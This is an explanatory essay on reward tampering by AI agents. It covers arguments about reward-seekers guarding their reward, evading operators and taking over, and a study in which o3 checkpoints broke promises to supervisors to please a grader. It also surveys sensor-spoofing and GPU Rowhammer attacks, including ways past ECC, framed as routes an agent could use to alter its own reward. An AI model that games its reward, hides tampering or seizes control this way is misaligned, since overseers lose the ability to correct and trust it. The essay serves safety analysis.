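Turner limits his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards. Other agents learn a model that predicts the reward of each possible plan, then carry out the plan with the highest predicted reward. For these agents, reward is part of the rule for choosing actions. Turner accepts that AIXI, which plans in this way, would seize its reward, but he doesn't think real systems are approaching AIXI. He suspects the outcome depends on how much of an agent's computation is search when it makes a decision.

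Even a planner's choice depends heavily on what its reward model has learned. The cleaning robot from the first section earns −66 over 12 steps by cleaning. Suppose its model assigns some probability to reward depending on the camera image and the rest to reward depending on the floor itself. If the robot permanently covers the lens and reward depends on the floor, it earns −144. Covering the lens therefore has a higher expected reward than cleaning only if the model gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 54%.

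But the robot could cover the lens for one step, look at the reward and go back to cleaning if the trick has failed. It then loses only 12 points from a failure, for a total of −78, and the threshold drops to 15%.

The distinction between the two families of algorithms is also not sharp. A model-free algorithm can train a network to model its surroundings and plan within them if planning earns more reward. Turner's restriction applies to the training algorithm, and the trained network may work quite differently. Conversely, an algorithm that plans with a reward model can still produce an agent that pursues something else.

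### Agents that reason about how they are scored

Unlike Turner's trash robot, which had no concept of reward when its training began, a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward functions and badly behaved AI before anyone trains it with rewards. Turner therefore withdraws one of his original arguments in a follow-up essay on his site, TurnTrout. He had argued that thoughts about reward couldn't become central to an agent because it wouldn't have any early in training. If it does have them, reward can strengthen them like any other thoughts. Turner also worries that a model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward and may then act it out.

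Turner still expects that ordinary training alone won't turn a system into a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and do so by acting on the signal itself. Finding an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests, wouldn't count because that is specification gaming, which he says his 2022 essay was never about.

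More recent arguments start from the fact that very different motives can earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that reward-seeking, almost arbitrary long-term goals, and Turner's collection of chiseled habits can all produce behavior that training favors. High reward in training can't show which of these an agent has, so the argument has to be about which one training is more likely to produce.

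Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking. Wanting a high score is a simple goal that helps in every task, so every task may strengthen it, while a habit of putting away trash gets stronger only when there is trash. Turner's 2022 essay allowed for this in agents trained on both mazes and sonnets, but noted that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks. An agent with a hidden long-term goal would also score well, but it would first have to reason that seeking reward now serves that goal later. Scoring well in training never requires that extra step, so it might disappear. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that reward-seekers will arise, and thinks related motives are just as plausible, such as wanting to be the model that the company deploys.

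Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognize a test.

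In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but a coding task then turns out to require it. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

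The researchers found a similar trend with harmless preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to cheat on its tests raised its average gap in the grader's favor from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study.

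This is good evidence that training can produce more than habits about the task. The o3 checkpoints had beliefs about how their work would be scored, and acted on them against the wishes of the people in charge. But a model that breaks a promise to finish its task is earning approval through an intact reward process, which is very different from altering that process. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. And the checkpoints had received no safety training. Turner's prediction is about interference with the signal, so the study doesn't settle it, and incidents with deployed models provide more direct evidence.

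### An idle machine or a guarded one

Suppose an agent values the reward signal itself and has gained control of it. Its reward register has 8 bits, so it can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and it now reads 255. The agent can't raise the number any further, but it won't necessarily sit idle and do no harm.

A host of Hear This Idea similarly asked Cohen whether an agent would change a memory cell first, since that is much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because if people notice the change and switch the machine off the next day, the agent loses all its later reward. It does better if it also stops them. This is the survival equivalence from Ring and Orseau's paper, with a technician in place of the simpleton.

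How much a guard is worth depends on how likely the reward is to stop. Suppose that failures, such as a power cut or a repair, occur at random at a constant rate, and that the first one ends the reward for good. If the agent expects λ failures over its horizon, the share of the maximum reward it can expect is

(1 − e^−λ) / λ.

With one expected failure over 1,000 steps, the agent collects an average of 63% of the maximum reward. A guard that cuts expected failures to 0.1 raises that to 95%. At 255 points per step, the guard adds about 81,000 points to the expected total, even though the register reads 255 before and after the agent builds it.

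A further guard that cuts expected failures to 0.01 raises the share to 99.5%, and another tenfold cut raises it to 99.95%. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and Cohen's most alarming conclusion depends on there always being something left to gain. In a version of the argument published in The Conversation, the agent can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and would end up competing with people for every joule on Earth.

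That conclusion holds only if guarding takes away nothing the agent cares about. If each new guard reduced the agent's reward by 1% of the maximum, the agent would build the first two and stop, because the third would add less than half a percent. Cohen answers that the agent just picks actions to maximize reward, and that it's unclear how a designer would make it treat energy use as a drawback.

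If a hardware fault holds the register at 255 whatever anyone does, every action earns the same reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer guarding the register to anything else. Turner allows the same exception for AIXI, which he expects to seize its reward unless that reward is something like a constant. If a machine is still learning by policy gradients, its algorithm strengthens actions that earn more than expected. A constant 255 soon becomes the expected reward, so the updates nearly stop and the machine keeps doing whatever it was doing when the number froze, whether that was sitting still, sweeping the floor or blocking the door.

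The ceiling of 255 also matters. Without it, the agent could widen the register to 16 bits, score up to 65,535, and then keep building bigger registers. A ceiling removes the motive to expand the register and gives the agent something to lose. Suppose the agent loses all its reward if an attempt to build a guard fails. Going from 63% to 95% is worth the attempt if the risk of failure is below about 34%, but going from 95% to 99.5% is worth it only if the risk is below about 4%.

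Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes making use of this caution. If an AI mainly wants something that is easy to provide, such as a high score, developers could provide it for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. If they supply 99% of what it wants, it should try to seize control only when its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep supplying it. That threshold is about 94% for an AI that is 95% confident, and about 50% for one that is 50% confident. Redwood Research doesn't expect this to hold forever, since a vastly superhuman AI might be nearly certain of success. An AI that also had more ambitious goals would still have a reason to take over.

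A short horizon weakens the motive to guard much more than a ceiling does. At the same failure rate of one per 1,000 steps, an agent that cares about the next 10 steps expects 99.5% of the maximum without a guard. A guard would add less than a twentieth of one step's reward, so it isn't worth one step of work. However, the agent may be able to lengthen its own horizon. Cohen gives the example of an agent that maximizes its reward until a timer goes off, but could break the timer. Its designers would have to consider how long breaking the timer would take rather than how long conquering the world would take.

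An AI may also seek reward over a longer horizon than its designers think. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which could include work from many separate conversations. An AI that treats its whole deployment as one episode has time for a takeover, while one that cares only about the reward credited to its current action almost certainly doesn't.

Short horizons also make tampering easier to detect. An agent that cares only about the current episode should tamper even if it expects its developers to notice afterwards. Developers could test for this by offering the agent control of its own training in an isolated container. Cohen's long-term planner would have a reason to wait. Redwood Research warns that if developers train away the agents they catch, they may be left with more patient ones.

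Finally, the agent might need to reach its goal only once, like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker. If the goal is for the register to read 255 at some point, a single write achieves it, and an agent that is sure of this has no reason to guard the register afterward. But if the goal is for the register to read 255 at the end of step 1,000, the register has to hold that value until then. The chance that it does is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number of failures. This is 37% with one expected failure and 90% with the guard. That agent gains more from guarding its register than one that collects reward at every step.

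## Feeding a sensor false input

An agent can physically manipulate a sensor's input in two ways to get a better reading than it has earned. It can change the sensor's surroundings, for example by putting a lamp beside a thermometer, so that the sensor works as designed but measures conditions the agent has staged. Or it can drive the transducer, the part that produces the sensor's electrical signal, with a kind of energy it wasn't meant to measure. Sound can make a motionless accelerometer register motion, and light can make a microphone register speech.

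Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who attacked phones, smart speakers and vehicles. They weren't studying reward, but they measured what the hardware allows, and an agent would use the same hardware.

### Staged scenes

A staged scene works because a sensor measures a small place while the designers care about a larger one. Suppose a heating program earns reward when a thermometer reads 20 °C, and the room is at 15 °C. Heating the room's 50 cubic meters of air by 5 °C takes about 300,000 joules, even if no heat escapes through the walls. Heating the thermometer's five-gram metal probe by the same amount takes about 12 joules. If the program controls a lamp next to the probe, it can earn the same reward with far less energy by warming only the probe, and the thermometer will still measure the probe's temperature correctly.

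Mirrors can similarly create false readings in LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Suppose a flat mirror three meters ahead of a robot is angled to reflect a pulse toward a wall four meters to the side. The pulse travels seven meters to the wall and returns by the same path, so the sensor records a surface seven meters straight ahead. The mirror hides whatever is behind it and adds a copy of the wall to the scan. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat mirrors, without electronics, to add objects to a LiDAR scan and to remove them. They confirmed the geometry in controlled experiments with real equipment, then tested different arrangements in a driving simulator.

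Some sensors rely on outside signals that someone can forge. A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that such forgeries are often accurate only to within meters. An agent might be able to fake its position without a transmitter. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its positioning receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

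Forged laser pulses can also make a vehicle miscalculate its position. Many robots estimate their movement by sliding each new LiDAR scan over the last one until the two line up, so false points can shift the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first practical attack on the positioning of self-driving vehicles that uses this method. Attacks developed before *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) often failed in city streets and indoors, where scans contain many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* got much better results there by coordinating the shape of the false points with their movement over time, but a check against the vehicle's motion sensors detected the attack.

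An agent would find this harder to copy than the mirror. Light travels 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a pulse that arrives one nanosecond late makes a point appear 15 centimeters farther away. The agent would need a second laser with very precise timing, which few robots would otherwise need.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) distinguish these cases from the second route, which they call out-of-band signal injection, in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They exclude a flame held to a thermometer because the flame changes the quantity the thermometer measures. They also exclude forged satellite signals and LiDAR pulses because those arrive through a channel the sensor is supposed to receive.

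One example shows that whether an attack counts as out-of-band depends on what the sensor's designers intended. Some medical infusion pumps count drops of medicine as they pass through an infrared beam, and an infrared laser outside the pump can disturb the count. The detector is built to measure infrared, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen still class the attack as out-of-band because the detector was never supposed to receive light from outside and a cover could have kept it out.

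Both routes count as input tampering, but they need different fixes. A cover or filter can keep stray energy out of a sensor, but it can't filter out the light from a photograph of a clean floor while letting in the light from a real one.

### How the wrong energy gets in

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch by a distance d. The chip measures d and calculates the acceleration as kd/m, where k is the stiffness of the springs and m is the mass. Anything else that moves the mass also produces a reading.

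Sound can move the sensor's spring-mounted mass through resonance. Each sound wave pushes the mass only weakly, but pushes at the mass's natural frequency build up, as they do on a playground swing. This frequency is typically several thousand cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in an accelerometer. In a gyroscope, which measures rotation, it is usually above 19,000 Hz, too high for most adults to hear.

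Resonance alone produces a signal that swings equally far in both directions, thousands of times a second. Real movements are much slower, so designers add a filter that blocks fast signals. The false signal can get past this filter in two ways.

The first is rectification, which turns a fast swing into a steady offset. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input v by a constant. A real one also adds a small amount proportional to the square of the input, so its output is roughly a₁v + a₂v². If the input is V sin(ωt), the squared term equals

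a₂V²/2 − (a₂V²/2) cos(2ωt).

The filter blocks the cosine but passes the constant a₂V²/2. An amplifier whose range is too small for the signal also produces a constant offset, because it cuts off more of the signal on one side than on the other and the average is no longer zero. The chip then registers a steady acceleration, "as if the chip is on a launching rocket" (Trippel, Weisse et al., *WALNUT*, 2017).

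The second is aliasing, which happens when a computer samples a signal too slowly. Suppose a 5,000 Hz wave gets through a poor filter and the computer samples it 1,500 times a second. The wave completes three and a third cycles between samples. The samples don't show the three whole cycles, so they look the same as samples of a 500 Hz wave, which completes a third of a cycle in that time. A 4,500 Hz wave completes exactly three cycles between samples, so the computer records the same value every time.

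A wave of frequency F sampled at a rate Fs appears to have the frequency ε, where F = n·Fs + ε and n is the whole number that makes ε smallest. A constant false reading is hard to maintain because any drift in Fs is multiplied by n. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, give the example of a 20,000 Hz tone sampled at 200 Hz. Here n is 100, so a drift of 0.01 Hz in the sampling rate changes the apparent frequency by 1 Hz, and the constant reading starts to swing back and forth once a second. They saw this in a stationary iPhone, whose gyroscope output kept changing pace while they played an unchanging tone.

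A wire between a sensor and its computer acts as a weak antenna, and an amplifier can rectify the radio waves it picks up, turning them into a steady voltage. In one experiment that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, a radio transmitter behind a thick wall raised an infant incubator's reading of skin temperature by 3.4 °C or lowered it by 4.5 °C. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it can only show that a message came from a particular sensor and wasn't altered on the way, and the false voltage is present before the message is created.

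### Sound and accelerometers

Trippel and colleagues tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They put the sensors in a soundproof chamber with a loudspeaker 10 centimeters above them and played tones from 2,000 to 30,000 Hz in steps of 50 Hz, at about 110 decibels. They took 256 readings at each tone and looked for a change of at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity.

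Fifteen of the models gave fluctuating false readings, the sign of a poor filter, and 13 gave steady ones, the sign of an overloaded amplifier. Both copies of each model behaved identically. Three models, all made for cars, showed no effect. The unaffected sensors were mostly the larger ones.

The researchers made some sensors trace the word "WALNUT" in their readings by varying the loudness or timing of the tone. They could control the readings indefinitely when using the amplifier. Control through aliasing lasted only a second or two on digital sensors, and longer on analog sensors with steadier sampling.

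In the result most relevant to reward tampering, the researchers linked a Fitbit activity tracker to a website that gives reward points for exercise and played a tone at it for about 40 minutes. The tracker counted 2,100 steps and earned 21 points without moving, though the researchers didn't claim the rewards. They didn't need to shape the signal, because a step counter detects fluctuations and resonance produces them.

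In another test, a phone app controlled a toy car according to the phone's tilt. A second app played a prepared audio file through the same phone's speaker. The sound changed the accelerometer's readings and drove the car forward and backward.

That phone already gives an agent the actuator it needs, since the speaker is in the same case as the accelerometer. Suppose an exercise-coaching program runs on the phone and earns reward for the steps the phone counts. The program can read the accelerometer, so it would also have feedback. It would still lack a model of the sensor, in particular its resonant frequency. Trippel and colleagues' search for that frequency covered 561 tones. At their slowest sampling rate of 400 readings per second, taking 256 readings per tone requires 0.64 seconds, so a program could run the whole search in about six minutes.

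The agent would have to think of feeding the sensor false input, or discover the effect by accident. A step counter makes such an accident more useful, because a tone that produces a few false steps earns a little extra reward, and training can build on that.

### Light and microphones

The type of microphone used in phones has a thin membrane that bends when sound hits it and a chip that turns the bending into a voltage. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) found that a laser beam whose brightness rises and falls like a sound wave makes the microphone produce the corresponding signal. This works across the whole range of human hearing, so the light can carry speech.

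To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed a narrow beam of light at each part in turn. The chip responded most strongly, and less than a tenth of a milliwatt was enough to saturate it. Light striking a semiconductor creates a small current, and the circuit amplifies this current along with the genuine signal. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped that response. But the microphone still produced a signal when the beam hit the membrane, so they concluded that light probably also makes the membrane vibrate.

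They then tested 17 voice-controlled systems. A system counted as vulnerable at a given power if it recognized each of four spoken commands three times in a row. At a distance of 30 centimeters, all 17 were vulnerable at 60 milliwatts or less, and the most sensitive needed only half a milliwatt. With a beam of 5 milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, two smart speakers responded at 110 meters, the full length of the corridor.

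The human attackers needed a clear line of sight to the microphone, a device of the same model to study beforehand, and a way to tell whether a command had worked. They could often tell by watching the speaker's indicator lights.

An agent would rarely have a reason to do any of this. The assistant in Cohen's example, which works to hear "perfect, that's great", could play a recording of those words through an ordinary loudspeaker. This would be a staged scene, with the microphone working properly. Light would be better only if no loudspeaker were within range or someone nearby would hear the recording.

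A trial-and-error learner would also struggle to discover the laser method. A garbled command gets no response, so the learner has no partial success to build on, unlike with the step counter. An agent would have to plan the attack in advance.

### What an agent can reach

A robot with an arm can reach its own camera, so it avoids several problems that human attackers face. Zhang and colleagues explain that a printed image designed to mislead a car's camera has to work from many distances and angles, because the car keeps moving. If the cleaning robot tapes a photograph to its mast, the photograph moves with the camera and always looks the same. A robot may not even need a photograph, since a simulated hand fooled a camera just by where it placed itself.

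Software without a body can act only through the devices connected to it. A chatbot that exchanges text with one user can't touch a thermometer, though it might persuade the user to move one. A program on a phone can use the speaker, screen, flashlight and vibration motor, and the motor can shake the phone's accelerometer. A program that runs a building may control the warm air that blows past its own thermostat.

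The toy car experiment shows that software permissions don't fully determine what a program can affect. The phone's operating system is supposed to stop one app from interfering with another, and the app that played the audio file had no permission to control the car. It could still affect the car because the sound traveled through the phone itself to the accelerometer. But an app without access to the accelerometer would get no direct feedback on the sound's effect, and Trippel and colleagues had prepared their file in advance.

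Most programs have easier ways to fake sensor input than physical tricks. A program that can write to the folder where a camera saves its pictures can replace a picture without any knowledge of optics. Physical tricks therefore matter most for robots, and for software whose designers have blocked digital tampering but left it in control of a speaker, lamp or heater near a sensor.

An agent differs most from an outside attacker in that it can see the sensor's readings. Tu and colleagues criticized the aliasing tests in WALNUT because the researchers had wired the bare sensors to a circuit board and could see the readings live, which a real attacker could not. Tu and colleagues instead used sound from outside on 25 complete devices, including virtual-reality headsets and self-balancing scooters, after studying how identical devices behaved. The sound affected 23 of the devices, and they could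 control 17.

But a robot that reads its own accelerometer has the access to sensor output that Tu and colleagues considered unrealistic. It can see when a false reading starts to drift and adjust the tone that produces it. Even if the designers hide the sensor's output from the robot, its reward still contains some information about what the sensor registered.

### Human attackers with laboratory equipment

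In all of these demonstrations, people chose a target, studied it and built something to attack it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in 2019 that researchers had openly conducted out-of-band attacks only in laboratories. Zhang and colleagues add that many results come from testing one sensor on its own. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in their survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines several sensors. It would be reasonable to conclude that we can learn little from this work about what a machine would do to itself.

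This objection is weakest on equipment. Trippel and colleagues used a $5 speaker to add steps to the Fitbit, and the phone needed only its own speaker. But the researchers could choose a tool to suit the sensor, while a robot has only the parts its designers gave it. A cleaning robot with no loudspeaker can't use resonance, even if it understands how resonance works.

Lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle. The researchers knew that microscopic springs resonate and that slow sampling distorts fast signals. A robot that learned only from its rewards would know neither, and training can't strengthen a trick that the robot has never tried. Covering a camera is much easier to discover by accident, because almost any robot with an arm will block its own view at some point. A system built on a language model may know these facts already, since its training text probably includes discussions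 of these experiments. It could try a tone deliberately, for the same reason that Cohen's agent tries the sheet of paper.

An agent's goal may also be easier to achieve than an attacker's. To make a car brake, an attacker usually has to make a false object appear in a particular place for many camera frames in a row. If the attack has a 90% chance of working on each frame, independently of the others, it has only a 53% chance of working on six in a row. An agent whose reward adds up frame by frame doesn't need consecutive successes, so it would collect 90% of the false reward on average. It doesn't need much precision either. The cleaning robot gets a perfect score from a completely black picture, which would be useless to someone trying to make a car detect a pedestrian.

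The second route could be most useful to an agent for avoiding notice. A technician will see a cloth over a lens, but probably won't hear a tone above 20,000 Hz or see an infrared beam. Ordinary supervision deters an agent from testing such tricks only while its operators are likely to catch it, so a less visible method would weaken that deterrent.

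## Changing the reward where it is stored

After the counting program scores a picture, the cleaning robot's reward is stored as a pattern of electrical charge in a memory chip. A program can try to change the reward with an ordinary write command, which an operating system can block. But stored charge also leaks, and a program can cause leaks in memory it has no permission to write to.

### How reading one row disturbs another

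The main memory of most computers is DRAM, which stores each bit in a capacitor that is either charged or empty. The capacitors form a grid. To read a single bit, the chip opens the whole row that contains it, copies the row into a buffer and later closes it. Because the capacitors leak, the chip also has to refresh each row many times a second, which tops up the charged ones.

Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes them leak faster. A few openings do no harm, but if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads it as empty. The next refresh then makes the error permanent, and the bit has flipped although nothing wrote to it. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

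Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, summarize the 2014 study in which they first documented the effect. Of 129 memory modules, 110 had Rowhammer errors, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most vulnerable cells flipped after a neighboring row was opened 139,000 times. The test equipment opened a row every 55 nanoseconds, so this took less than 8 milliseconds, while memory is normally refreshed every 64 milliseconds. The errors disappeared when the researchers refreshed the memory every 8 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 145,000 openings. They also disappeared when openings were more than 500 nanoseconds apart, which allows at most 128,000 between normal refreshes.

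Operating systems keep programs out of each other's memory by checking which addresses each one uses. A hammering program reads only its own addresses, so it passes every check, but it can flip bits in an adjacent memory row, which may belong to a different program, such as the one that stores the reward.

Two of Kim and colleagues' findings matter for an agent. First, each vulnerable cell flips in only one direction, because leakage can empty a capacitor but can't fill it. Both directions occur on the same chip, since some cells store a 1 as charge and others a 0. Second, the flips are repeatable. Over 70% of the faulty cells failed in all ten rounds of a test, so a trick that worked once would probably work again, and training could reinforce it.

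### What one flip does to a reward

Programs often store a reward as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent and 23 store the fraction. A reward of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, which means 2^(126 − 127). If the top exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the reward becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

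| Stored reward | Bit that flips | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 | lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| 1 | top exponent bit | infinity |
| −12 | top exponent bit | −3.5 × 10^−38 |

Of the 32 possible flips, 25 would raise a reward of 0.5, but only seven would raise it by more than 0.01. The last row of the table shows the cleaning robot with twelve dirty patches in view. The exponent of its reward already starts with a 1, so flipping that bit makes the number tiny instead of huge. The result is a negative number almost exactly equal to 0, the score for a spotless floor.

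Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Clipping would reduce 1.7 × 10^38 to 1. The flip would still double a correct reward of 0.5, but the agent would get no more reward than it could by doing the task perfectly.

Clipping might make it easier for an agent to learn to tamper with its stored reward. A 32-bit float can't hold numbers above about 3.4 × 10^38, so an algorithm that squares its prediction errors would overflow on the first unclipped reward of about that size, which would probably ruin the policy. An agent can learn from a reward clipped to 1, and that reward also looks normal in a log unless the program records the number before clipping it.

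If the program clips the reward before storing it, the clipping does not limit the effect of a later flip. Clipping also doesn't correct the cleaning robot's false 0, because 0 is a score the robot could have earned.

### Defences inside the chip

Newer memory has a built-in countermeasure, Target Row Refresh, which watches for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows at a time, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it by opening many other rows as decoys.

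Kim and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no tracking. Each time a row closes, the memory refreshes one of its two neighbours with a probability of 0.001. A given neighbour therefore has a 0.0005 chance of being refreshed each time, and the chance that it is never refreshed in 139,000 openings is 0.9995^139,000, or about 6 × 10^−31. The extra refreshes slowed programs by an average of 0.2%.

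But smaller cells need fewer openings to flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) note in *GPUHammer* that the minimum number had fallen from 139,000 to 10,000 in the next generation of computer memory and to 4,800 in one type of phone memory. It was 12,300 in one graphics card tested later. With 12,300 openings, the same setting leaves a neighbour unrefreshed about 0.2% of the time, and an attacker can try many times a minute. Restoring the old margin would take a refresh probability about eleven times as high.

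### One, two and three wrong bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs flips after they happen, using extra stored bits. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. A toy version has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. Four of them hold data, and the memory controller sets the other four so that the whole block contains an even number of 1s, and so does each of three groups:

- group A: cells 1, 3, 5 and 7
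- group B: cells 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group C: cells 4, 5, 6 and 7

When the controller reads the block, it counts the 1s again. An odd total suggests that a single bit has flipped. To find it, the controller adds 1 if group A has an odd number of 1s, 2 if group B does and 4 if group C does. The sum is the number of the faulty cell.

| Cells that flip | Whole block | Odd groups | What the controller does | Result |
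|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | odd | A and C | flips cell 5 back | correct data |
| 3 and 5 | even | B and C | reports an error it can't repair | unusable data, but a warning |
| 3, 5 and 7 | odd | A | flips cell 1 | four wrong bits and no warning |

Three flips give the same check result as a single error in cell 1, so the controller flips that cell. This adds a fourth wrong bit and makes every count even, so the block passes all later checks. Kim and colleagues had already found up to four flips close together in 2014, and warned that simple ECC could not prevent every Rowhammer error.

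### Graphics processors

Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own DRAM. Workstation cards often use GDDR6 memory, while the largest server cards use stacked chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until 2025, nobody had publicly shown Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. GPU memory takes about four times as long to access as ordinary memory and is refreshed more often, so an attacker can fit fewer accesses between refreshes.

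GPUHammer, from Chris Lin's group at the University of Toronto, was the first attack to succeed. It flipped eight bits across four banks, the separate blocks of a memory chip, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. The researchers then used single flips to damage image-recognition models. They targeted the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, where a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. On the project's website, Lin and colleagues report that one flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. ECC would have corrected all eight flips because they were single-bit errors, but it slows the card by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of its memory.

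In spring 2026, three attacks went beyond damaging data to taking control of the card. They targeted the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations and so keep programs out of each other's memory. If a bit flip changes the right entry, one of the program's own addresses can lead to a page table. The program can then edit that table with ordinary write commands and give itself access to everything on the card. This is much more useful for reward tampering than flipping a bit of the reward, because the program could write any number into the register, as often as needed.

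Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used this method to get full control of the host computer from an ordinary GPU program. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach, was switched on during the attack. The team used a hardware fault to take over the card, then got from the card to the computer through what team member Gururaj Saileshwar, quoted in The Hacker News, called "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver".

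The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came from separate teams and reached the computer's main memory only with the IOMMU off, which is the default setting according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on a workstation card. ECC still seemed an adequate defence against all three attacks, although Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable models with ECC off by default.

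*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a far stronger attack. It concentrates its row openings on the rows next to the target, whereas earlier GPU attacks spread them evenly over targets and decoys. With ECC off, it flipped about 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four models of workstation card. The table compares the five attacks on the A6000. The flip counts come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from them, assuming the flips fall at random.

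| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Chance that a given bit can flip | Expected double flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | 1 in 540 million | 0.000002 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | 1 in 480 million | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | 1 in 190 million | 0.00002 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | 1 in 11 million | 0.004 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | 1 in 75,000 | 98 |

Each team tested its own card, so some of the variation comes from the cards. But Lin and colleagues also ran the GPUHammer pattern on their A6000, and on that card GPUThor flipped 2,602 times as many bits as GPUHammer.

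The last column shows why ECC seemed to be enough. NVIDIA's error-correcting code appears to protect memory in 16-byte blocks. If N blocks have an average of λ flips each, about Nλ²/2 will contain two. Doubling the flip rate therefore quadruples the number of double flips and multiplies the number of triple flips by eight. On four banks of an RTX A5000, the most vulnerable card, this formula predicts 266 double flips, and the researchers counted 306. Across all four cards, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips, both on the A5000.

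These counts come from cards with ECC off. The researchers couldn't turn ECC on for the A5000, which they rented in the cloud, so they used their own A6000 to test whether ECC would stop an attack. In four banks they found 94 double errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple error that it "corrected" into a wrong value, as in the toy example. The triple error let them take control of the host computer with both ECC and the IOMMU on. After about four days of searching for suitable cells, the attack on the page tables took under two minutes.

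The program could also use some double errors, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, and the program needed less than 1 millisecond to take over the computer. The takeover worked only with the IOMMU off.

Unlike a human attacker, an agent that tried this on its own card could shut itself down, because a detected double error stops every program on the card. Careless hammering caused about one such crash per hour on the A6000, and after 18 hours the card was flagged as defective. The four-day search was designed to avoid these crashes by locating the weak cells one at a time. The attack would be faster on a card without ECC, where GPUThor went from start to full control in about a minute.

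### Memory with no known flips

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on other cards, testing one gigabyte of memory on each. They found no flips on an A30 with HBM2, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or several other GDDR6 cards, including some from a newer generation. The GPUHammer team had earlier found no flips on an A100, a server card with HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers found flips on most of 25 GDDR6 cards but none on cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

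This makes data centres less exposed, since large training runs mostly use HBM cards. NVIDIA advises using data-centre products where security matters most and combining ECC with the IOMMU, according to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. A robot or a small laboratory is more likely to depend on a vulnerable workstation card.

HBM can still suffer bit flips, however. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, produced Rowhammer flips in six HBM2 chips on laboratory boards. They also found undocumented defences in a modern chip, which may partly explain why programs on real cards have failed to cause flips. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found flips from a related effect in four HBM2 chips, but only with refreshes stopped for one to four seconds, which no ordinary program could do.

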